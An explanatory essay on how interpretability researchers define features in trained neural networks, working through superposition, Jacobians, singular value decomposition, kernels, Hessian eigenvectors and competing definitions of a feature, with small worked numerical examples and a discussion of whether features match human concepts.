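# How features of trained neural networks are defined, and whether they match human concepts

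## The mathematics needed to define a feature

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the function does some job well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. No engineer writes down the resulting procedure, so anyone who wants to know how a trained network works has to analyze it after training. Researchers call the parts they look for features. An image classifier might have a feature for curves and another for dog snouts, and a language model might have one for plural nouns.

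*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "feature": the "vehicle", an item inside the network that represents something, and the "content", which is what that item represents. For example, if a pattern of numbers in the network represents dog snouts, the pattern is the vehicle and dog snouts are the content. The vehicle is the part that needs a mathematical definition. The content may or may not be a human concept, meaning a category or property that people recognise and use in their own reasoning, whether or not a single word names it.

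Many definitions of a feature come from linear algebra. Researchers factorise a matrix of derivatives, or of similarities between inputs, and call the resulting factors features. Whether these factors match human concepts depends on both the network and the kinds of factors the method can produce.

### Activations and directions

A neural network can be written as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the parameters. Each layer between the input and the output computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the parameters to a computer program and the activations to the program's memory, because the parameters stay the same from one input to the next while the activations change.

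A network small enough to work through by hand will be useful. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two neurons in its only hidden layer:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 0x₂), h₂ = ReLU(4x₁ + 5x₂), output y = 2h₁ − h₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. On the input (1, 2), the activations are (3, 14) and the output is −8. On the input (1, −1), ReLU replaces the second neuron's negative value with zero, so the activations are (3, 0) and the output is 6.

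The activations of a layer are a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a vector w of length 1, and the inner product w·h measures how far the activations h extend along it. A single neuron is the special case where w points along an axis. But nothing obliges the meaningful directions to be axes. In word embeddings, the vectors by which language models encode words, "gender" and "royalty" seem to be directions that cut across the axes, so that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands at "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give this as an example of the general picture they work with, in which features of the input correspond to directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the picture as an equation:

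activations ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on input x.

We might expect neurons to matter because ReLU acts on each one separately, which makes the axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. A word embedding has no such function acting on it, so one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have the same model with different axes.

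### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even where the axes are special, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are not rare. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, but the explanations captured more than half the variance in activity for only 5,203 of them.

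A person has to judge what counts as "unrelated", though, and can get it wrong. One reply to the post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is examining a direction that tracks entropy. It goes up when the system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it must be polysemantic, when in fact it has a single meaning that the researcher doesn't know.

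Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, and the two are often confused. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature picks up some interference from others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt a definition which requires that the feature directions have nonzero inner products with one another and that a single decoder can recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy.

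Their smallest example puts two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the layer stores only the difference, h = f₁ − f₂, which is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each feature is present independently 5% of the time, that happens on one input in 400, and a decoder built from ReLUs recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers only 50%, however rare the features are. A linear test could therefore do badly on a feature that the layer clearly represents.

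Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce arrangements like this. They trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them and let their directions overlap. Overlapping directions can also interfere little in a wide layer. For 50,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions, the classical lower bound on the largest overlap is an inner product of about 0.015.

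It is less certain how much of this happens in full-sized language models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore found strong superposition in four families of open models. They measured it at the last matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and counted each token as a feature. Shi and colleagues point out that this leaves the intermediate layers unmeasured.

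Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features each align with a single neuron, rotating the layer by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause, using the example of a neuron that can only be on or off and must help predict which of four equally likely, mutually exclusive features is present. The prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.82 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.69 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

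### Three Jacobians

If directions matter more than neurons, derivatives are a natural way to look for them. A Jacobian is a matrix of first derivatives, where each entry gives the rate at which one quantity changes with another. A network has at least three sets of quantities worth differentiating, so the word "Jacobian" is ambiguous unless the quantities are specified.

The parameter Jacobian holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. It has one column per weight and one row for each output on each input in a dataset. In the small network above, the input (1, 2) contributes the row (2, 4, −1, −2, 3, 14). The first four entries correspond to the hidden-layer weights 3, 0, 4 and 5, and the last two to the output weights. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates that the matrix would take up 40,000 gigabytes for a language model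 with 100 million parameters and 100 outputs, evaluated on 1,000 inputs.

The input-output Jacobian holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, with the weights held fixed. At (1, 2) it is the single row (2, −5), so a small increase in x₂ lowers the output by five times that amount.

The layer-to-layer Jacobian holds the derivatives of one layer's activations with respect to those of an earlier layer. Treating the input as the earlier layer, at (1, 2) it is

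J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]]

with the rows written one after the other. At (1, −1) the second neuron is off and the matrix becomes [[3, 0], [0, 0]]. The other two Jacobians change with the input as well. Any feature that one extracts from a Jacobian therefore either belongs to one particular input or depends on some way of combining many inputs.

### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. J has the eigenvalue 5 along (0, 1) and the eigenvalue 3 along (1, −2). These directions are not perpendicular. Eigenvectors are also an odd choice here, because J turns changes in the inputs into changes in the neurons, and there is no particular reason to want the same list of numbers to describe both.

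The singular value decomposition (SVD) uses separate sets of directions for the input and output. For each input direction vᵢ, it gives an output direction uᵢ and a gain σᵢ, called the singular value, such that Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. The vᵢ are the right singular vectors and the uᵢ are the left singular vectors. As Driscoll and Braun explain in *Singular value decomposition*, giving up a single basis for both spaces makes it possible to have perpendicular directions in each.

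To find the vᵢ, multiply J by its transpose Jᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* uses this very J as its example:

JᵀJ = [[25, 20], [20, 25]]

This matrix maps (1, 1) to (45, 45) and (1, −1) to (5, −5), so its eigenvalues are 45 and 5. Scaling these eigenvectors to length 1 gives the right singular vectors, v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The gains are the square roots of the eigenvalues, √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. Applying J to each vᵢ and dividing by its gain gives the output directions, u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10.

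In terms of the network, a small nudge that raises both inputs equally moves the hidden activations exactly three times as far as a nudge of the same size that raises one input and lowers the other. The SVD has split J into two separate channels:

J = [[1.5, 1.5], [4.5, 4.5]] + [[1.5, −1.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

The textbook prints v₂ and u₂ with the opposite signs, which is equally correct because flipping both leaves the product unchanged. A singular vector therefore determines a line, but not a direction along it. If one direction is supposed to mean "present", other information is needed to determine which one.

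Multiplying in the other order gives JJᵀ = [[9, 12], [12, 41]], whose eigenvalues are also 45 and 5. The two products always have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If JᵀJv = λv, then multiplying both sides by J gives JJᵀ(Jv) = λ(Jv). When λ is nonzero, Jv is also nonzero, so it is an eigenvector of JJᵀ with the same eigenvalue. One can therefore work with whichever product is smaller. With Lin's figures, JᵀJ would have 100 million rows, while JJᵀ would have 100,000 and fit in about 40 gigabytes.

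Two properties of the SVD matter a great deal once people start calling singular vectors features.

Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another for any matrix, so we can't learn anything about the network from this. If a layer used two feature directions 60 degrees apart, the SVD could match at most one of them. This is a concern for language models because *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence, from a fairly small set of features paired with human ratings, that the directions of related concepts are far from perpendicular and that the alignment between them carries information about how the concepts are related.

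The other property is that when two singular values are equal, the SVD fixes the corresponding vectors only up to a rotation. The matrix [[2, 0], [0, 2]] doubles everything, so any perpendicular pair of directions works equally well. Nearly equal values cause a similar problem. The matrices [[2.01, 0], [0, 1.99]] and [[2, 0.01], [0.01, 2]] differ by 0.01 in each entry and have the same singular values, 2.01 and 1.99, but the singular vectors of one are at 45 degrees to those of the other. A little noise in the weights or the data could therefore turn one set of vectors into the other. The tied vectors still have the same span, the whole plane (or larger subspace) that they cover together. Lin therefore compares entire subspaces by taking a basis of perpendicular unit vectors for each and adding up the squared inner products between all pairs of vectors, one from each basis. Rotating either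 basis within its subspace leaves the total unchanged.

Both problems can occur together in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues saw in their trained networks. If only one feature is active, and its value is positive, a ReLU decoder recovers it perfectly. If W is the matrix whose columns are the three directions, then WWᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix. The gains in the SVD of W are therefore equal, and the output directions can be any perpendicular pair in the plane. Such a pair can contain at most one of the three feature directions, and may contain none. Sparse autoencoders are meant to get around this limit by learning a dictionary with more directions than dimensions.

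### Kernels and feature maps

Instead of asking which directions a network uses, one can ask which inputs it treats as similar. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, x and z, as an inner product:

k(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z)

The function φ, which maps an input x to a vector, is called the feature map. "Feature" has a looser sense here because every coordinate of φ(x) counts as a feature, whether or not people can interpret it.

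A kernel gives the similarity between any two inputs, but it does not determine which coordinates produce those similarities. For example, the kernel k(x, z) = (x·z)², for inputs with two numbers each, has the feature map φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the inner product x·z is 5, so the kernel gives 25. Applying the feature map first gives φ(x) = (1, 2√2, 4) and φ(z) = (9, 3√2, 1), whose inner product is also 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. The four-coordinate map (x₁², x₁x₂, x₁x₂, x₂²) produces exactly the same kernel.

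On a dataset, the kernel becomes a square matrix with one row and one column per input, and its eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of the matrix whose rows are the φ vectors. Suppose φ sends one input to (3, 0) and another to (4, 5). Stacking those vectors as rows gives J again, and the matrix of similarities is JJᵀ = [[9, 12], [12, 41]]. Its top eigenvector, (1, 3)/√10, assigns about 0.32 to the first input and 0.95 to the second. An eigenvector of a kernel matrix thus gives one number per input, which fits the form Lin wants for a candidate feature, a function that takes an input and returns a score. The matching right singular vector, (1, 1)/√2, is a direction in the space of φ's outputs.

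The kernel depends on the choice of φ. If φ(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, the stacked rows are the parameter Jacobian and the kernel is the neural tangent kernel. For the little network, the inputs (1, 2) and (1, −1) have the rows (2, 4, −1, −2, 3, 14) and (2, −2, 0, 0, 3, 0), so their similarity is 5.

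## What researchers mean by a feature

Many people who study trained networks use the word "feature" more narrowly than in the mathematics of kernels. At least five definitions are in use, and they differ on whether a feature belongs to the input or to the network, and on whether a person has to be able to recognise it.

### Five definitions

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that a language model encodes in its activations. For example, given the word "dog", a model might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Under this definition, a property that people can't interpret is not a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also requires interpretability, but it defines a feature as a direction in the network's activation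 space that corresponds to an interpretable concept.

Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as interpretable properties but decided against it. They gave the example of AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, which might discover an important chemical structure that people don't understand at first. Under this definition, the structure would become a feature only once people understood it, even if the model's weights had not changed.

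**A function of the input.** *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image models, defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that assigns one number to each input. In a network, a feature is a neuron or a linear combination of neurons. In the two-neuron network used earlier, h₁, h₂, 2h₁ − h₂ and every other weighted sum of the two neurons are all features. The essay uses "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to a property people can articulate, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The definition of a feature doesn't require this, so the essay's claim that the features in neural networks are typically meaningful could turn out to be false.

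A property that people can describe is not always a human concept, though. Olah and colleagues found neurons in the image model Inception v1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. These neurons seem to help the model find the edges of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. People can describe this pattern in one sentence, but they don't ordinarily reason with it, and the researchers hadn't expected to find neurons that detect it.

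This definition is too broad. Elhage and colleagues point out that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in some sense that "cat plus car" is not, yet all three are functions of the input.

For their own work, Elhage and colleagues took a feature to be a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. Curves qualify because curve detectors repeatedly appear in sophisticated vision models. "Cat plus car" presumably doesn't, because the hope is that a larger network would give cats and cars separate neurons. A property can qualify even if humans don't recognize it, so a chemical structure represented by AlphaFold could be a feature too.

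They admit that the definition is slightly circular, because features are supposed to help explain what neurons do, yet the definition uses neurons to determine what counts as a feature. A short forum post, *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, objects that this leaves open the main question of which things a large network would dedicate neurons to. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a researcher at Google DeepMind points out that the definition also assumes the world comes in separate properties for a network to pick up. Even a property that looks simple, such as "dog", covers greyhounds and every other breed, and it isn't obvious whether a large network should have a neuron for dogs, one for each breed, or both.

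**A primitive of the algorithm.** A feature in this sense is something the network computes with, like a variable in a program. This definition also doesn't require that humans recognize the feature. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the example of a loop counter, which keeps track of how many times a procedure has run. The program needs the counter, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or the output. Someone could easily understand it by reading the whole program, but probably not by looking only at the inputs that activate it.

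In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) give a related definition of features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. They deliberately don't require that people can understand a feature, because networks may rely on patterns that mean nothing to us. However, a unit that can't be broken down could still play no part in the algorithm.

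Defining features as the primitives of a network's algorithm is difficult because the network may not have one clean algorithm, or researchers may be unable to find it. Researchers have gone through several accounts of how a single layer works, even in a small network trained on modular addition.

A feature can mean **an internal unit that one can intervene on**. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list what researchers have called features: neurons, directions, entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, and nodes in circuits (parts of a network that together carry out some task). A researcher can change any of these and see what happens. The paper itself defines a feature in purely geometric terms, as any subspace of a representation, and treats whether it is interpretable as an empirical question.

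This definition doesn't mention people, but researchers often rely on human judgment when they apply it. A common working version requires that manipulating the unit changes the network's behaviour in a sensible way, and someone has to decide what is sensible.

The differences are easier to see with particular components. The table shows which of them count as features under each definition.

| Component | Interpretable property | Function of the input | Neuron in a large network | Primitive of the algorithm | Unit for intervention |
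|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Neuron for cat faces and car fronts | No | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Direction for a protein structure nobody understands | No | Yes | If it forms reliably | If the model computes with it | Yes |
| Loop counter | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of the confusion comes from using "feature" both for what a network represents (an "interpretable property") and for the part of the network that represents it (a "unit for intervention"). Some researchers now use "feature" only for the property and call the internal representation a "latent", but this usage is far from universal.

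### The circularity argument

Whether human recognition is part of the definition affects what a study of features can discover. The argument has two branches:

1. Suppose that a component counts as a feature only if people can interpret it.
2. A researcher looking for features will then keep the components that people can interpret and discard the rest.
3. If the researcher reports that the network's features are interpretable, this follows from the definition. It would be true of any network that had features at all.
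4. Suppose instead that a component can be a feature even if nobody can interpret it.
5. Finding a feature then leaves open whether it matches a human concept.
6. The researcher therefore needs a separate test of the match, one that played no part in selecting the features.

Studies of interpretable features still have value under the first branch. A network might not have had a direction that tracks Arabic text, so finding one is a discovery, as is finding how much of the network's behaviour such directions account for. The low success rate of short explanations for GPT-2's neurons is informative because nobody had selected those neurons for being interpretable.

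By this argument, finding many interpretable features in a network does not show that the network's features are interpretable in general. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates two assumptions that researchers often treat as one: that a network represents the variables it computes with as directions, and that each of those directions has a single meaning people can understand. Either could be true without the other. Researchers rely on both when they rank methods by the share of directions that people can explain. If they then improve a method by raising that score, its features will be interpretable partly because the researchers selected for interpretability.

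A search that finds no interpretable directions is also ambiguous, because the network may not use directions as its variables, or it may use directions that people can't interpret. A commenter on the essay doubts that existing techniques can distinguish these cases. The essay's author thinks they can be distinguished in principle, for example by finding a structure that clearly does something in the algorithm but doesn't fit the view that features are directions.

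### Defining concepts separately

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, takes the second approach and uses two definitions. It defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge that is identifiable across different contexts. For example, the word "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and a reader may need the rest of the sentence to know which. The concept of a financial institution, however, stays much the same wherever it occurs. A concept can be a familiar category such as "dog" or "red", or it can be specific to machines and have no natural human description.

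A feature is then a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curved surface. Its activation has to predict the presence or expression of a concept, and it has to be causally relevant to that concept. If a feature represents blue, for instance, strengthening it should push the model's output towards blue things, and suppressing it should push the output away from them.

Under these definitions, whether a component is a feature is a different question from whether people share the concept it represents. This avoids the circularity, as long as one sticks to the formal definition. The survey is not entirely consistent, because just before the definition it uses "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, which makes human interpretability a requirement again.

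Machine-specific concepts pose a harder problem. To check that a feature predicts a concept, researchers must know when the concept is present without consulting the feature. This is easy for Arabic text, because people who recognise the script can label the inputs, but nobody can label inputs for a concept that people don't have. If researchers treat the feature's own activation as the sign that the concept is present, the prediction succeeds automatically and the circularity returns. They would need an independent sign, such as a separately trained network that groups the same inputs together. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little to identify such concepts.

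A definition can also start from the human concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives a definition by Freiesleben, under which part of a model represents a concept if it activates on inputs that contain instances of the concept, and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. Taken literally, a part that is active on every input meets the first condition for every concept, so the definition relies mostly on the second condition to rule parts out. This definition avoids the labelling problem, but it can't be used to find concepts that people lack.

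Even when the concept is familiar, finding one feature that works doesn't show that it is the network's only representation of that concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that researchers can use to make a language model refuse requests or comply with them. The model might also represent refusal in other layers or in other geometric forms.

### Red and blue eggs and cubes

The same activations can also have several descriptions, each with its own set of features. Imagine a model that looks at a picture and reports which of four objects is in it: a red egg, a blue egg, a red cube or a blue cube. We have twenty pictures to examine it with. Suppose that, apart from minor details, the activations at one layer are

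h = c·a + s·b

where c is 1 for red and −1 for blue, s is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg, and a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1.

The obvious description has two property features, colour and shape, and a later layer is used to compute the answer from both. Ignoring minor details, the earlier layer produces only four activation vectors: a + b for a red cube, a − b for a red egg, −a + b for a blue cube and −a − b for a blue egg. So one could also describe it as having four object features, exactly one of which is active at a time. Or one could give each of the twenty pictures its own feature. All three descriptions account for the model's answers on all twenty pictures.

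How we describe a network's features affects how closely they seem to match human concepts. "Red" and "cube" are human concepts. "Red egg" is easy to put into words, but few people sort things that way, and a single picture isn't a category.

One proposal is that such descriptions form a spectrum, with memorised data points at one end, the primitives of the algorithm at the other, and groups of inputs that the network treats alike in between. All of these can be useful. For example, if the model's internals are similar within each of the four groups of objects, a tester can check the four groups rather than every possible picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defends a similar pluralism. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without having to decide which is the true level, and the paper recommends judging descriptions of networks by how well they support prediction,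 causal understanding and intervention.

However, the three descriptions are interchangeable only for the twenty pictures. If each picture has its own feature, we have no prediction for a twenty-first. The property description predicts that subtracting 2a from the activations will turn a red egg into a blue egg and a red cube into a blue cube. The object description is compatible with this but gives no reason to expect it.

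Now suppose that the layer had instead computed

h = c·a + s·b + c·s·e

where e is a third direction of length 1, perpendicular to the other two. Changing a red cube into a blue one now means subtracting 2a + 2e, while for an egg it means subtracting 2a − 2e. No single change of colour works for both shapes. If the four objects are equally common, colour and shape account for only two thirds of the variance, and the four object features do better. We can measure which equation fits, so the choice between descriptions is not purely a matter of what we want to use them for.

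A preference for sparsity, meaning few active features per input, can favour the object description over the property description. The features in a sparse autoencoder usually can't be negative, so "red", "blue", "egg" and "cube" each need their own, and two of these four are active for every picture. The object description also has four features, but only one is active per picture, so it is sparser. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same problem with colours and shapes that often occur together: the autoencoder can use one active feature instead of two by learning "red triangle" rather than "red" and "triangle". *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives a version with three colours and three shapes, where a large enough dictionary could learn the nine combinations instead of the six underlying features.

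More varied data can reverse this preference. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk from the window every day. This person might find it useful to invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree", which removes the advantage. They prove more generally that if every combination of the underlying features occurs, with enough variation in their strengths, no other well-behaved dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer active features per input.

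The eggs and cubes don't meet this condition, since nothing is both red and blue or both an egg and a cube. If we add colourless drawings of eggs and cubes, and plain patches of red and blue, a dictionary with only one active feature per picture needs eight features, while "red", "blue", "egg" and "cube" still cover everything. Making a dictionary larger doesn't necessarily lead to memorisation either. In tests on two models that turn texts into vectors, Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary they trained.

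The idea of a spectrum also combines two things that do not always go together: how finely a description divides the inputs, and whether the network computes with the resulting parts. A language model may simply have memorised the birth dates of celebrities, in which case the individual facts are the primitives and the two ends of the spectrum coincide. A coarse description can also be far from the algorithm. In the eggs-and-cubes network, the product c·s divides the objects into two groups, with red cubes and blue eggs in one and everything else in the other. But when h = c·a + s·b, no direction in the layer tracks that product, and the network does not need it to name the objects.

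## Features from how outputs depend on parameters

*Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq, 2022) proposes defining features by how a trained network's outputs would change if its parameters were slightly different. These features are functions of the input, as in *Zoom In*, but they are derived from the parameter Jacobian.

The proposal grew out of research on training, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal axis per parameter, a trained network sits at the bottom of a basin. In a broad basin, the parameters can change a lot before the loss rises much. Training may be more likely to end in a broad basin because it is easier to reach by chance, and some researchers suspected that networks in broad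 basins also do better on new data. McDougall and colleagues argued that a basin's breadth depends on how many independent features the network has and how large they are.

### The Hessian at a perfect fit

Suppose that the network produces one number, f(x, Θ), for each input x, where Θ stands for all the parameters. The loss adds up an error for each input in the dataset:

L(Θ) = Σ l(f(x, Θ), y(x))

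Here y(x) is the correct answer for x, and l might be half the squared error, ½(f − y)². The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the parameters. At a minimum the first derivatives are zero, so a small change δ in the parameters raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. The eigenvectors of H are the main axes of the basin, and the eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along them.

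Applying the chain rule twice gives the entry of H for the parameters Θⱼ and Θₖ:

Hⱼₖ = Σ [ l″ · (∂f/∂Θⱼ)(∂f/∂Θₖ) + l′ · ∂²f/∂Θⱼ∂Θₖ ]

where l′ and l″ are the first and second derivatives of the error with respect to the output. If the network fits every example perfectly, l′ is zero each time, and everything involving the second derivatives of f disappears. McDougall and colleagues assumed a perfect fit, and admitted in a footnote that they weren't sure what happens without one. In matrix form, this leaves

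H = JᵀCJ

J is the parameter Jacobian, with one row per input and one column per parameter. C is a diagonal matrix holding the value of l″ for each input. For half the squared error, l″ is always 1, so H is JᵀJ.

Each column of J lists the derivative of the output with respect to one parameter, on every input in the dataset. The column is therefore a function of the input, and McDougall and colleagues treat it as a feature. The entry Hⱼₖ is the inner product of features j and k over the data, which is the sum of their products on each input. If it is zero, the features are orthogonal.

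An eigenvector v of H contains the weights for combining these columns into a new function:

φ(x) = v₁ ∂f/∂Θ₁ + v₂ ∂f/∂Θ₂ + …

Different eigenvectors give functions that are orthogonal over the data, and each eigenvalue is the squared length of its function. In the SVD of J, the eigenvectors of JᵀJ are the right singular vectors, and the functions, scaled to length 1, are the left singular vectors.

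### A network with three terms

The example in the post is a network that computes

f(x) = Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂ cos x

The derivatives with respect to the three parameters are 1, x and cos x. On the inputs −π/2, 0 and π/2, the Jacobian is

J = [[1, −1.571, 0], [1, 0, 1], [1, 1.571, 0]]

and the matrix of inner products, called a Gram matrix, is

JᵀJ = [[3, 0, 1], [0, 4.935, 0], [1, 0, 1]]

The zeros mean that x is orthogonal to both the constant and the cosine on these inputs. But the constant and the cosine have an inner product of 1, so they can't both be eigenfeatures. The eigenvectors of the matrix give the following functions.

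| Eigenvalue | Function | Values at −π/2, 0 and π/2, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.935 | x | (−0.707, 0, 0.707) |
| 3.414 | 0.924 + 0.383 cos x | (0.5, 0.707, 0.5) |
| 0.586 | 0.383 − 0.924 cos x | (0.5, −0.707, 0.5) |

A person describing this network would probably name the constant, x and the cosine, since those are the terms in its formula. The eigenvectors recover x but mix the constant with the cosine. One mixture is positive on all three inputs and somewhat larger at the middle one, and the other has opposite signs at the middle input and the two ends. Moving the parameters a small distance along the first mixture raises the loss nearly six times as much as moving them the same distance along the second.

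The mixing depends on the data, so it can change even when the network's formula and parameters stay the same. If the inputs were instead −π, −π/2, 0, 0, π/2 and π, with zero appearing twice, the cosines would sum to zero and all three terms would be orthogonal. The eigenvectors would then recover exactly the terms a person would name, with eigenvalues of 24.67, 6 and 4.

Singular vectors are perpendicular, which is a problem here too because human concepts often occur together. If pictures of snow in a dataset usually also contain skis, the functions that detect snow and skis will have a large inner product, so they can't both be eigenfeatures. The derivation works for any smooth function with adjustable parameters, and doesn't refer to concepts or even to neural networks.

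### Redundant parameters

An eigenvalue of zero means that some change in the parameters leaves every output on the dataset the same, at least for very small changes. Suppose we add a fourth term, Θ₃ cos²(x/2), to the network. Because cos²(x/2) = ½ + ½ cos x, raising Θ₃ by 2 while lowering Θ₀ and Θ₂ by 1 leaves the outputs the same. The network now has four parameters but only three independent features, so the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue.

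The data alone can also make a parameter redundant. If we remove the input 0 from the original dataset, the cosine is zero on both remaining inputs, so Θ₂ no longer affects the loss. It would still matter a great deal on other inputs.

An earlier post, *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, analyzed the same redundancy using the rows of the Jacobian, which correspond to inputs, rather than the columns. It argued that basins are flat when the gradients for different inputs are linearly dependent, usually because the network has discarded information that distinguishes those inputs. For example, a network that computes only Θ₀ + Θ₂ cos x gives the same output for −π/2 and π/2 whatever its parameters, so the rows for these inputs are identical and together place only one constraint on the parameters.

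In a deep network, one redundancy can produce many zero eigenvalues. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer whose activations are linearly dependent. For example, one neuron's activation might always be the sum of two others'. If the next layer has 100 neurons, the weights into each of them can change in a way that leaves its input unchanged, which gives 100 zero eigenvalues.

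These counts cover a whole dataset, so they include a parameter even if it matters for only one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method to look for parameters that are redundant on some inputs but not others. It splits a network's parameters into simple components and trains the components so that as few as possible are needed for any one input.

### How the choice of parameters affects the features

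Now write the same network with Θ₁ = 10Θ₁′:

f(x) = Θ₀ + 10Θ₁′x + Θ₂ cos x

If Θ₁′ is a tenth of the old Θ₁, every output stays the same. But the derivative with respect to Θ₁′ is 10x instead of x, so the eigenvalue for x rises a hundredfold, from 4.935 to 493.5.

A change of parameters can also change the features. If we leave Θ₁ alone and write Θ₂ = 10Θ₂′, the feature that was (0.5, 0.707, 0.5) on the data becomes about (0.01, 1, 0.01), which is almost a pure cosine. A linear change of parameters can make any three orthogonal functions on these three inputs the eigenfeatures, with any positive eigenvalues. The number of nonzero eigenvalues stays the same, and so does the set of linear combinations of the columns of J.

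Always using the network's own weights as the parameters doesn't rule this out, because many networks have several settings of the same weights that compute the same function. In the two-neuron network used earlier, we can change the first neuron from ReLU(3x₁) to ReLU(30x₁) and its output weight from 2 to 0.2 without changing the output. But on the input (1, 2), the derivative with respect to the incoming weight falls from 2 to 0.2, and the derivative with respect to the output weight rises from 3 to 30. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proves that rescalings of this kind can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as large as we like, for any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. So an eigenvalue on its own doesn't measure how important a feature is to the function the network computes.

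Researchers have looked for quantities that rescaling doesn't change. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) points out that multiplying every parameter's scale by the same factor multiplies every eigenvalue by the square of that factor, so each eigenvalue's share of the total stays the same. But the shares stay the same only if every scale changes by the same factor. Replacing Θ₁ alone with 10Θ₁′ raises x's share from 55% to 99%.

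Another answer relies on the penalty that training often places on large weights. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) argues that rescaling a parameter changes the model unless its penalty is rescaled too. The penalty on Θ₁′ would have to be 100 times as strong as the penalty on Θ₁, which would keep the ratio of eigenvalue to penalty the same. A penalty also distinguishes the two versions of the two-neuron network. The squares of the weights 3 and 2 add up to 13, while those of 30 and 0.2 add up to just over 900, so training would favour the original. The features then depend on the penalty as well as the network, but at least the penalty was part of the network's training.

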